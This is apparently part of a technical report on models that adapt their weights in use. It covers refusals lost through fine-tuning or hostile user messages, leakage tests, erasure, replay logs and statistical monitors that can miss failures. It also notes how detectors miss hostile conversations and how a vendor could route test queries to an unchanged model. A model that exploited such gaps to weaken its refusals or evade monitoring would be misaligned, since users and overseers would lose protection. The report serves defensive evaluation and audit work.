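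An operator should check for lost refusals by repeating the tests for forgetting with several sets of harmful requests and several random seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores, and *SafeTune* (2026) warns against relying on a single benchmark. The tests should also include multi-step tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a model that looked safe in chat tests after further safety training but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

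Hostile users can exploit the same weakness. Two studies, one by Khattar and colleagues and one by Feng, Qu and colleagues, found that updating a model on users' messages can weaken its refusals. One proposed detector missed this in later tests.

### When the model's answers enter the record

A model may also learn from records it helped to write. Suppose 100 patients mention that penicillin once gave them a stomach ache. The model drafts their notes and wrongly records an allergy for ten of them. Doctors correct six of those drafts and sign the other four. At each patient's next four visits, staff copy the allergy list into the new note.

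The four mistakes now appear in 20 notes. The correct notes don't multiply, because they contain no allergy to copy. If the model trains on everything that mentions the episode, 20 of its 116 examples are wrong, or 17%, even though only 4% of the patients originally had a wrong note. All the copies come from the model's own drafts, though they look like agreement among many clinicians. Training on them makes the model more likely to record the same false allergy for the next patient.

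A model can also change the outcomes it learns from. If it warns of sepsis and doctors treat the patient early, the record may show warning signs followed by a recovery. A model that trains on this record without accounting for the treatment could learn that the signs are harmless. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a freight company gets no new travel times for a road its model routes drivers away from.

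The main check is to record where each statement came from. The operator can then leave out the model's own drafts, count a copied statement only once, and use a recorded allergy as a training label only if a person or a test confirmed it independently. A signature on an unedited draft is weak evidence of independent confirmation. When the model learns from outcomes, the training data should also include what people did after the model gave its advice.

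Using a frozen model to write the drafts would help with part of the problem, as it did in Luo and colleagues' self-training experiments. But a frozen model that mislabels a stomach ache as an allergy would still put that error into the record.

### Personal data in the weights

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them word for word, especially if the passages were repeated many times. Saka's recall tests suggest that a few small updates may store little that anyone could recover. However, In-Place Test-Time Training is designed to strengthen the link between a token and whatever followed it, which helps a model recall a contract but is worrying if the tokens are a patient's name and diagnosis. TLM gives the greatest weight to the text that is hardest for the model to predict, and names and record numbers are hard to predict.

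The risk is greatest when several clients share an adapter. A hospital's assistant might complete a sentence with a detail about another hospital's patient, or a bank's assistant might reveal one company's planned takeover to a competitor. No database access would appear in the logs, because the information would come from the weights.

An evaluator can test for such leaks with invented records. The evaluator adds a fictional patient with a random ten-digit number to one client's test stream, lets the model adapt, and then uses another client's account to measure the probability the model assigns to that number. The evaluator compares this with the probabilities of 999 other random numbers that never appeared in the stream. If the model has learned nothing about the planted number, that number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The evaluator should repeat the test with many invented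 records, some of which appear several times. If the tests find no leak, that result applies only to the prompts the evaluator tried.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as records the law requires it to keep. A hospital has a duty to keep a patient's notes, but that duty does not obviously cover traces of them in a model's weights. Whether the weights contain personal data depends largely on whether someone could realistically extract it, which is another reason to run the test.

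If they do, the work needed to erase the data depends on how long the changes last. Under per-query adaptation, the operator deletes the stored query and any saved copy of the adapted weights. Under session adaptation, the operator deletes that session's adapter as well. Erasure is much harder under continual adaptation, because the data may have influenced every later update. The only dependable method is to restore a copy of the weights from before the data arrived and repeat the later training without it.

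Suppose a patient writes to the illustrative service on day 30 and asks for erasure on day 90. The operator would have to rerun about 600,000 later queries and delete the copies of the weights saved during those 60 days. If the update rule uses pseudo-labels, the operator would also have to generate new ones, because the patient's message helped shape the weights that produced the old ones. If the adapted weights were reset every night, they would hold at most one day of data, and the operator would need to remove the message only from the logs and any saved copies.

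### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The operator can **screen inputs** before the model trains on them. In Feng, Qu and colleagues' tests, a filter on incoming messages flagged every hostile conversation before its final request. A perplexity-based detector, tested on one model, flagged none of the successful hostile conversations. Before relying on such a filter, a hospital would need to know how many ordinary messages it rejects, because clinical questions often mention poisons and overdoses.

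Training on harmless examples can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and a filter for harmful content cannot prevent this because the examples contain nothing for it to detect. A filter for personal data can remove names and numbers, but a rare diagnosis together with an age and a village may still identify someone. Filtering can also skew what the model learns. If a filter rejects more messages from people who write in a second language, the model will adapt mainly to everyone else.

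**Separate adapters** prevent one client's data from reaching another client through the weights, as long as the software never mixes them up. This follows from the design, although the leakage test can reveal mistakes in the software. An adapter with 42 million weights takes up about 84 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so 500 clients would need 42 gigabytes. Akyürek and colleagues found that the effect on accuracy depends on the task. A small clinic's adapter has little data to learn from, and separate adapters don't stop one patient's data from reaching another patient of the same hospital.

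**Limits on the size of updates** seem to delay harm more reliably than they prevent it. In tests by He and colleagues, penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour still led to a decline in nearly all settings. Limiting the direction of an update may be more effective. *RefusalGuard* constrains training to preserve the internal structure behind refusals. When models were trained on school mathematics, it kept them much safer than ordinary LoRA training did, with competitive mathematics scores. The number of trainable weights may matter too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study of one vision-language agent in which misbehaviour grew steadily with the size of the adapter.

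Several studies have compared other safeguards with plain majority voting. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Safeguard | Study | Before training | Plain majority vote | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious updates after weak votes | Wang and colleagues, one mathematics test | 39.5 | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| True answers to a chosen 20% of questions | Wang, Lu and colleagues, six mathematics benchmarks | 25.4 | 36.5 | 43.6 |
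| Extra votes for answers that pass an outside check | *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, logic puzzles | 52.1 | 48.6 | 78.5 |
| No reward without a clear majority | *What If Consensus Lies?*, five benchmarks | 23.6 | 41.6 | 49.3 |

The first row shows the method's best result. In a comparison on two other benchmarks, adjusting the caution to the strength of the vote added only 1.0 and 3.8 percentage points. The method still collapsed in two of the 30 combinations.

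**Trusted data** has stronger evidence behind it, but the choice of data matters. Wang, Lu and colleagues' model scored 44.6% with true answers to all the questions, only one point more than with true answers to the 20% they chose. It scored 35.5% with true answers to a random 20% and pseudo-labels for the rest, slightly worse than with no true answers. Several of the methods they compared did better when the model trained only on the questions with true answers.

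The paper's method uses two small classifiers. One estimates which pseudo-labels are reliable, and the other picks the questions where a wrong label would mislead training most. People answer those questions, and the system discards the remaining pseudo-labels classified as unreliable. This would be expensive outside mathematics. In the illustrative service, having people answer 20% of questions would mean 2,000 a day, or 33 hours of specialist time at one minute each.

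A tool can sometimes supply the trusted information instead. In the logic puzzles, a second language model translated each solution into formal constraints, and a solver checked them. Such checks can also be wrong. In the mathematics tests, the checking model was right only 73% to 75% of the time, so *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives checked answers extra votes but keeps the others. A checker that is too weak can make the pseudo-labels less stable than plain voting does.

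Trusted data can also include the model's earlier answers, but these are only as reliable as the model. Wang and colleagues stored answers that every attempt had agreed on, and trained the model on them again if the majority answer later changed. Removing this step lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. But if a stored answer was wrong, the step would preserve the error. Examples of correct refusals are safer for preserving safety behaviour because people can check them in advance.

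The operator can also **refuse to update** the model. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, it only discourages answers that are both rare and uncertain. Most of the reported gain over plain voting came from a single benchmark on which plain voting broke down during training. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, the average gain was only 1.6 points.

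These thresholds would not have caught the error in the earlier example of the overloaded pallet, where the wrong answer had 50% of the votes and a lead of 25 points, enough to earn the reward. Refusing to learn from weak votes helps when the model is unsure, but catching an error it makes consistently requires an answer from outside the model. Where no such answer will arrive, as with many treatment decisions, the operator can still let the model answer that kind of question but exclude it from training.

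## Keeping records that let a decision be reproduced

Months after a hospital's assistant suggests a dose, an auditor may ask which weights produced the answer and whether they would produce it again. A version number is enough to identify a frozen model's weights, because everyone who used version 4.2 used the same ones. When a model adapts in use, the version number identifies only the base weights and perhaps the update rule. If the illustrative service updated its adapter after every query, it would use 10,000 sets of weights a day under one version number.

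Afdideh and colleagues link versioning to permanent changes, monitoring to cumulative ones and rollback to transient ones. A fingerprint, or hash, is a more precise label for weights that keep changing. It is a short string that software computes from the stored numbers. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one bit of the weights gives a different fingerprint. The operator cannot restore weights from a fingerprint, so they also need a copy of the weights or a way to recompute them.

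### Storing adapters or recomputing them

The simplest method is to save the adapter that produced each answer. In the illustrative service, each 42-million-parameter adapter takes up 84 MB, so saving 10,000 a day takes 0.84 TB daily, or about 307 TB a year. The operator needs to store the base weights only once.

The alternative is replay, in which an auditor repeats the updates to arrive at the same weights. The operator keeps the update code, every input in order, the random seeds, the software and hardware settings, and the fingerprint of the base weights. If the model trains on its own answers, the log should include them so that the auditor doesn't have to generate them again.

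A replay can start from a checkpoint, a copy of the system saved partway through its updates. The checkpoint must include the optimiser's state as well as the adapter. A common optimiser keeps two running averages per weight. At four bytes each, these would add 336 MB and bring the checkpoint to 420 MB. Both methods also need the text of the queries, which takes up about 40 MB a day at 4 kilobytes per query.

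| What the illustrative service keeps, besides text and base weights | Storage per day | Updates to repeat for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every adapter, with one update per query | 840 GB | None |
| Every adapter, with one update per 100 queries | 8.4 GB | None |
| Hourly checkpoints, with one update per query | 10 GB | Up to about 420 |
| A nightly checkpoint, with one update per query | 0.42 GB | Up to 10,000 |
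| Nothing more, with a reset after every query | None | Only that query's own |

Replaying training from a log can reproduce a model's weights exactly. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged further training of three language models and then repeated it from the logs. For the largest model, the replay reproduced all 2,775,208,960 weights and the optimiser's state, bit for bit. The log of settings and example numbers took up 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint. It used a 32-byte record for each small batch of training examples, containing the random seed, the learning rate, the update number and some error checks. The replay took 3,192 seconds and the original training 3,183, so replay saves storage but not time. Each experiment used a single graphics processor (GPU) with fixed software, so none tested training spread over several GPUs.

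Gaps in the log matter less when the adapters themselves are stored. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained its adapters without fixing the random seed, so nobody can repeat the training exactly, but the saved adapters still reproduce every reported analysis. To check whether the approved update rule produced a stored adapter, however, an auditor has to repeat the update.

### Why a replay can fail

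Computers round the result of most additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the way it groups them often depends on the batch, the set of requests it is processing together.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, identifies varying batch sizes as the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same prompt even when they always choose the most probable token. Choosing tokens this way, a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when the lab asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

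That difference is harmless, but others may not be. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. Storing the right adapter therefore does not guarantee the same answer.

Updating the weights introduces more variation. A common routine for computing gradients in attention layers runs fastest when the GPU's cores add their results in whatever order they finish, and that order can vary from run to run. A model also generates an answer token by token but processes it all at once when training on it, which groups the sums differently. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard settings, recomputing the probabilities of generated tokens exactly reproduced only 1.0% to 47.7% of them.

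A tiny rounding difference can grow through later updates. TLM, the method that trains on the wording of questions, skips any question with a perplexity below about 20.09. If rounding puts a question's perplexity just below that threshold in the original run and just above it in the replay, the replay trains on a question that the original run skipped. Every later update in the replay then starts from different weights.

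*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even extremely small disturbances reliably made otherwise identical training runs diverge during the first phase of training. The effect faded quickly as training went on. An adapting model starts from trained weights, so it may be less sensitive, but thresholds and majority votes can still turn a rounding difference into a different update.

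### The cost of repeatable arithmetic

Operators can prevent much of this variation by making the GPU add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds without this method, 55 seconds with it, and 42 seconds with an improved version of it.

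vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, now have deterministic modes based on this idea. In tests by Xin and colleagues, these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Detent, their own method, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast calculation routines but fixes the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Those choices have to stay the same for answers to repeat, so they belong in the log too.

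A deterministic mode may not make a given model deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that models gave to possible next tokens under different batches, ways of dividing the prompt, and uses of stored intermediate results. With Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM configurations matched in every comparison, but one SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a text and reading it back. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed to match in every type of test. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but runs more slowly than the standard modes. Small mismatches need not change an answer, but a company that promises exact replay has to test its own combination of model, software and hardware.

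Those tests covered serving, but an adapting model also needs repeatable training. For small adapters, this may add little overhead. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of LoRA and full fine-tuning, found that a deterministic setting made training exactly repeatable with no extra overhead at its scale. However, training with the setting diverged from training without it from the first steps. An operator therefore cannot turn it on later to reproduce a run made without it, and should use the same setting in the tests before release.

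Replay may also have to work after the original GPUs are gone. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism (getting the same result on the same machine) from reproducibility (getting the same bits on different hardware). They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose every training step an auditor can repeat exactly on Nvidia hardware, Apple hardware or ordinary processors. Training was about five times slower than with optimised standard software. A hospital or bank might find it cheaper to keep one old machine with its original software.

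An earlier approach, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), has the trainer record which way certain intermediate results were rounded, so that an auditor with different hardware can round them the same way when repeating the training. Its largest language-model test was fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

A company could also combine the two methods, storing adapters only for answers with serious consequences and relying on replay for the rest. If 5% of the illustrative service's queries led to answers with serious consequences, it would store 42 GB of adapters a day.

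### Proving a reset and finding unapproved changes

Under per-query adaptation, the operator can fingerprint the adapter before the update, after it, and after the reset. The first and last fingerprints should match the released adapter's fingerprint. The optimiser's state needs the same check.

Donaghy and colleagues' system took about six seconds per training step to compute fingerprints, and they expect that using the GPU would greatly reduce this time. The illustrative adapter has about one-fortieth as many parameters as their model, so checking it should be much faster. The base weights take up 16 GB, and the operator could check them at start-up and at regular intervals.

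The software has to fingerprint the weights in the GPU's memory, because the fingerprint of the file on disk may stay the same when those weights change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes language models that update their own weights without changing the file they were shipped in. The file stores each weight as a code for a range of values, and each learned value stays within its range, so the code stays the same.

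As a second check after a reset, the operator asks fixed test questions with updates switched off and compares the token probabilities with those recorded at release. If the serving software is deterministic, they should match exactly. This can catch faults that fingerprints miss, such as software that restores the correct adapter but uses another client's adapter to answer. A few questions can still miss a change that affects only other subjects.

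In continual adaptation, the starting fingerprint in each log entry should match the final fingerprint in the previous entry. If they differ, something changed the weights outside the logged process. A new fingerprint is not in itself a warning, because every approved update produces one.

Matching entries do not prove that the approved rule made each change. An auditor can check this by rerunning a random sample of updates, starting from the stored adapters. If 1% of a day's 10,000 updates were improper, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one update were improper, the sample would have a 3% chance of including it.

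The operator and the auditor may also disagree about where two histories diverged. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* uses a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until one represents the whole run. If the final fingerprints differ, they compare fingerprints at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half that contains the first disagreement, and so on until they find it. For 10,000 updates, this takes about 14 comparisons.

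These checks assume that nobody has rewritten the log. Abdullah X warns that fingerprints offer no protection against an operator who can replace both a file and its recorded fingerprint. The operator could send each day's final fingerprint to an outside party. This would make later changes detectable without revealing patient or customer data, but it would not prevent the operator from logging false information.

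### A sample log entry

The table shows an invented entry from the illustrative service, which here runs in a hospital with continual adaptation. The system updates its adapter on the question before answering.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | 2,000; 9 March, 11:42:07 | Putting the updates in order |
| User | Random marker u-7731 | Finding a person's entries without storing a name |
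| Base weights | Version 4.2; fingerprint 9f2c…e1 | Loading the right starting model |
| Update rule | Code fingerprint 51ab…3d; one step; learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Repeating the update and comparing it with the approved rule |
| Adapter and optimiser before | c41e…07; 88d0…5a | Checking for changes since entry 1,999 |
| Input | Encrypted question and two pages of the dosing guide | Rerunning the update and the answer |
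| Random seeds | 4417 for the update; 9023 for the answer | Repeating random choices |
| Software and hardware | Program, driver and GPU versions; number format; deterministic settings | Rebuilding the same environment |
| Update decision | Applied; perplexity 41, threshold 20.09 | Explaining why the model trained on this input |
| Adapter and optimiser after | 7b90…c2; 13fe…96 | Identifying the weights that answered |
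| Answer | Encrypted text and token probabilities | Comparing a replay with the original |
| User's action | Doctor changed 500 mg to 250 mg | Separating the model's advice from the final decision |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint 2ad8…4f | Detecting missing or altered entries |

Software should read the technical details from the running machine instead of relying on a configuration file. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* did this for the device, driver and software versions in all 437 of its run records. Even so, one run used a 48 GB board whose reported name matched that of the intended device, so a GPU's name alone may not identify the hardware.

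### Keeping inputs for audit and deleting personal data

A replay needs every input since the last reset or checkpoint, but people may ask the operator to erase their personal data. If the operator deletes the text of entry 2,000, an auditor can no longer replay the updates that led to the day's remaining 8,000 answers, most of which went to other people.

Abdullah X tested a way to repeat training after deleting some examples. The replay replaces each deleted example with a blank that has no weight in the loss, and keeps the order, seeds and learning rates unchanged. The resulting weights exactly matched those from a separate run in which the same examples had no effect. Simply removing the examples, or closing the gaps they left, produced different weights.

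This gives the operator a clearly defined model to use after an erasure, but it does not recover the weights that produced the earlier answers. It can also mean repeating most of the training. If m deleted examples are scattered at random through the log, the operator must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the log on average, even with a checkpoint just before the first deleted example. That is half of the log for one example and 95% for 20.

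With stored adapters, the operator could still reproduce other people's answers after deleting a person's message. But an adapter may retain traces of the deleted message, which the leakage tests described earlier are meant to detect, so keeping it could undermine the erasure. Where the law requires the hospital or bank to keep a record, the operator may be able to hold the original input under restricted access until that duty ends.

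Frequent resets greatly reduce the conflict, because deleting a question then affects only the replay of answers given before the next reset. Without resets, deletion can affect the replay of every later answer until the next stored adapter or checkpoint. An operator using continual adaptation could therefore limit training to inputs it expects to be able to keep for the whole audit period.

Encryption makes deletion easier. If each person's text has its own key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. The log can keep fingerprints of the encrypted text, so the links between entries remain intact.

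Even a log without text can contain personal data. Abdullah X notes that example identifiers may conflict with a deletion policy if they encode someone's identity, and suggests keyed pseudonyms instead. Someone could recover a ten-digit patient number from an ordinary fingerprint by computing the fingerprints of all ten billion possible numbers and looking for a match. A fingerprint that depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

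### What customers of a hosted model can check

A hospital that uses a vendor's model over the internet can keep its own questions, documents and answers, but it usually cannot take a fingerprint of the weights or repeat an update. The vendor could attach a fingerprint to each answer. The hospital would then know when the vendor reported a change, but it could not check whether the fingerprint came from the weights that produced the answer.

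The hospital can also ask a fixed set of test questions every day. One changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed, since server load alone changed 2.5% of the answers in Xin and colleagues' test. The hospital should first repeat the questions many times to learn how much the answers normally vary, then look for changes larger than that. It should mix the test questions with ordinary queries so that the vendor cannot easily recognise them and send them to an unchanged model. If the vendor's model adapts continually, the contract should let the customer switch updates off for these questions.

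A customer that needs exact reproduction has to negotiate for it. The contract could require the vendor to keep the full log, store adapters for specified kinds of decision and let an independent auditor replay a sample. It should also set how long these records remain available if the customer leaves or the vendor closes.

Vendors may resist offering deterministic answers to individual customers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 requests in a batch needed a deterministic answer, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%. Detent's much smaller slowdown suggests that vendors could now offer such answers with less loss of throughput, but Xin and colleagues did not test a service that adapts to each customer.

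## Monitoring, stopping and rolling back an adapting model

Tests before release cannot cover every stream of inputs an adapting model will receive, so its operator has to keep measuring its performance in use and be ready to stop it. With per-query adaptation, this is much like monitoring a frozen model, but monitoring is harder with continual adaptation or long sessions.

### Why ordinary monitoring falls short

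Companies usually monitor a model by comparing its answers with later outcomes, which can take months to arrive. If the model is frozen, the comparison still applies to the weights in use. But if the illustrative service updated its adapter after every query, a comparison with an outcome that took 30 days to arrive would apply to weights from 300,000 updates earlier.

The model's confidence is available immediately, but adaptation changes its scale. Schirmer and colleagues point out that TENT tends to make a model more confident over time, so an alarm for answers below 80% confidence would go off less and less often, even if the answers were getting worse. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence from the validity of an uncertainty estimate, which depends on whether the estimate is right as often as stated under the conditions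 of use.

Frequent checking also causes false alarms, just as frequent release tests eventually let a bad version pass. If a daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%, assuming the days are independent. The operator could make every check stricter, but according to *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), the simple correction is too conservative because it ignores the dependence between successive checks.

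### An alarm that allows for constant checking

Schirmer and colleagues adapted a method for monitoring fixed models for use on models that keep changing. Their monitor tracks the running risk R̄_t, the average expected loss of all the models used so far. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the overall error rate since the start. The monitor compares it with R₀, the base model's error rate on the kind of data it was built for.

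The operator can only estimate these two rates from samples, so the monitor uses a cautious bound for each. U is an upper bound on R₀, calculated from labelled examples before release:

P(R₀ ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α_source

L_t is a lower bound on the running risk:

P(R̄_t ≥ L_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α_test

An ordinary confidence interval is reliable for one planned check. L_t has to hold for every t, so it is part of a confidence sequence, a series of bounds with the stated probability of all being correct, however often the operator checks. This stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. After 1,000 measurements with normally distributed noise, a 95% confidence sequence is about twice as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, according to a formula in Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*.

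The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where

L_t > U + ε_tol

ε_tol is the increase in error that the operator will tolerate. If the true increase never exceeds it, an alarm can occur only if L_t is too high at some step or U is too low. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most α_test + α_source. Schirmer and colleagues set these to 17.5% and 2.5%, which allows a one-in-five chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life. The guarantee holds however the inputs shift and however the model adapts, but the loss must have a fixed maximum and the inputs must be independent.

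The margin in U can exceed the tolerance. With N labelled examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/α_source)/(2N)), which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples. If the base model got 4% of those wrong and the operator tolerated a five-point rise, the alarm would go off only when L_t passed 13.3%. With 10,000 examples, the margin would be 1.4 points.

### Replacing the right answers with uncertainty

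This version of the monitor needs the right answers to recent queries. Schirmer and colleagues also built one that needs them only for the original labelled set. It measures a classifier's uncertainty about an input as

u = 1 − max_c p(c | x)

where p(c | x) is the probability that the model gives to class c. For error rates, the lower bound becomes

R̄_t ≥ (1/t) Σ_k P(u_k > λ_k) − P₀(u₀ > λ₀ and the answer is right)

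λ_k is the threshold above which an answer counts as uncertain, and P₀ is a probability on the original data. Suppose 20% of answers in use are uncertain. In the original labelled set, 6% of answers were uncertain but right. The bound then puts the error rate in use at 14% or more. The monitor estimates these shares from samples and applies a confidence sequence to the result.

Adaptation changes the scale of the model's confidence, so the monitor has to reset its threshold after each update. It runs the new model on the original labelled set and picks the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Schirmer and colleagues used 1,000 labelled examples. With that many, the illustrative service would have to answer 10 million calibration questions a day if it recalibrated after each of its 10,000 daily queries. They found that using only 100 examples made little difference,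 apart from a slight delay when the inputs changed gradually. They also suggest recalibrating less often.

The bound holds only under an assumption:

(1/t) Σ_k P_k(uncertain, right) ≤ P₀(uncertain, right) + (1/t) Σ_k P_k(confident, wrong)

Uncertain but right answers must not become more common in use than they were at the start, unless confident but wrong answers fully offset the increase. If adaptation made the model uncertain about answers it still got right, the monitor could raise a false alarm.

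The assumption does not protect against missed alarms. A model that becomes confidently wrong easily satisfies it, because confident errors increase the right-hand side, but those errors also leave the bound far below the true error rate. Majority-vote training can cause this failure by making the model's answers agree more as they get worse. Checking the assumption on live data requires correct answers, which the method was meant to avoid needing.

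### Where the monitor worked and where it failed

Schirmer and colleagues tested the label-free version on image classifiers with several adaptation methods, including TENT. The table shows the main results.

| Images | Change after training | Error above the limit? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | None | No | None |
| ImageNet with heavy added noise | Severe and immediate | Yes | In under 25 batches of 32 images |
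| Yearbook, US school portraits classified by gender | Trained on 1930–1969, tested on 1970–2013 | Yes | Similar |
| FMoW-Time, satellite images of 62 land uses | Trained on 2002–2014, tested on 2015–2017 | No | None |

They also made a classifier collapse by setting TENT's learning rate too high, until the classifier put every image in the same class. The monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. This is encouraging because the monitor depended on the failing model's uncertainty.

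A monitor that used the model's uncertainty as a substitute for right answers missed severe shifts when the update method adapted only a classifier's last layer. Such methods rescale that layer at every step, which made the uncertainty nearly the same for every image. Measuring how far an image's features lay from the typical features of the nearest class worked better. An operator therefore has to choose a substitute that suits the update rule and test the two together.

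Other researchers had less success with the label-free version. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to images until a fixed classifier's error passed the limit at step 600. A monitor with one true label per step raised an alarm at about step 800, but the label-free monitor had raised none by the end of the test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the label-free monitor, since Schirmer and colleagues had already found that their assumption is harder to satisfy when the model does not adapt. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that their detection delays may be too long where late detection is much worse than a false alarm.

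### Extending the method to generated text

Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitor only on classification. The version that uses correct labels should also work for a language model if reviewers can score each answer between 0 and 1. The label-free version can't be applied directly, because it relies on the highest class probability and free text has no short list of classes.

Zhang and colleagues offer a compromise in which people check a few answers and a second model judges many more. Their estimate at each step is

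R̂ = η·J_unlabelled + (H_labelled − η·J_labelled)

J is the error rate according to the second model, H is the error rate according to people, and η sets how much weight the second model's judgements get. Suppose the second model marks 8% of unchecked answers as wrong. On the answers that people also check, it marks 7% as wrong and people mark 10%. With η = 1, the estimate is 8 + 10 − 7 = 11%. The human checks correct the second model's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee does not depend on how good that model is.

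One test of this method used a small language model answering multiple-choice questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the running risk passed its limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450. The second model helped, but not enough to make up for having so few human labels.

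A monitor can also flag an error partway through an answer. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) had a separate model score each step of a mathematical solution and raised an alarm when a score fell below a fixed threshold. When this monitor caught a wrong solution, it did so about halfway through on average. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, it caught over 90% of wrong solutions, compared with about 50% for a monitor that used the language model's own token probabilities. A separate scorer has another advantage when the language model adapts, because the scorer's weights can stay frozen.

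*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies confidence sequences to repeated answers to a single prompt to bound how often the model gets that prompt wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor on language models with fixed weights, as did *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, so neither study shows how well its monitor would work on a model that changes in use.

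### How a running average delays the alarm

Because the running risk can hide a late failure, its alarm may come long after the trouble starts. Suppose the illustrative service gets 4% of answers wrong for ten days and then 10%, with an alarm line at 7%. After d bad days, the average reaches the line when

(10 × 4 + 10d)/(10 + d) = 7

40 + 10d = 70 + 7d

d = 10

The average takes ten more days to reach the threshold, even if the operator knows every error exactly. In that time the service gives 10,000 wrong answers, 6,000 more than at the old rate. After 100 good days, the delay would be 100 days.

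Averaging only recent answers shortens the delay. A four-day average reaches 7% after two bad days, whatever happened earlier. Restarting the average every week limits the delay to three and a half days. But shorter periods contain fewer reviewed answers, so chance affects them more, and each restart creates a new opportunity for a false alarm.

The table shows this trade-off when reviewers check 100 random answers a day and the alarm depends only on that day's errors. It assumes that days are independent and the normal error rate is 4%.

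| Errors in 100 answers that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 10% | Average time to detect a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21 days | 1.3 days | 4 days |
| 10 | 146 days | 1.8 days | 13 days |
| 11 | 447 days | 2.4 days | 27 days |

The strictest setting delays detection of a large rise in the error rate by only about one day. Small rises take much longer to detect, so a model with a 6% error rate would stay in service for weeks if a daily count were the only check.

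Shekhar and Ramdas combine old and recent data more systematically. At each step, their method builds one confidence sequence forwards from the start and another backwards from the present, and it raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. The expected delay grows with the inverse square of the change, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to detect. A longer good period does not increase this delay. In a simulated example, the mean of the data rose from 0 to 0.4 after 800 measurements, and one run raised an alarm at measurement 1,264.

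This method will eventually raise false alarms, with an average wait of at least 1/(2α) − 3/2 measurements before the first. With α = 0.001, that minimum average is about 500 measurements, or five days at 100 reviewed answers a day. To raise it to 500 days, the operator would have to set α to 0.00001, which would slow detection. The method also assumes a stable error rate before the change, which a model that keeps adapting may not have.

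Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the average. Their monitor works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is too high:

M_t = Π_i (1 + λ_i(z_i − ε))

M_t is the wealth, z_i is the loss on answer i, ε is the highest acceptable risk, and λ_i is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier answers. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δ. If the risk stays acceptable, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most δ.

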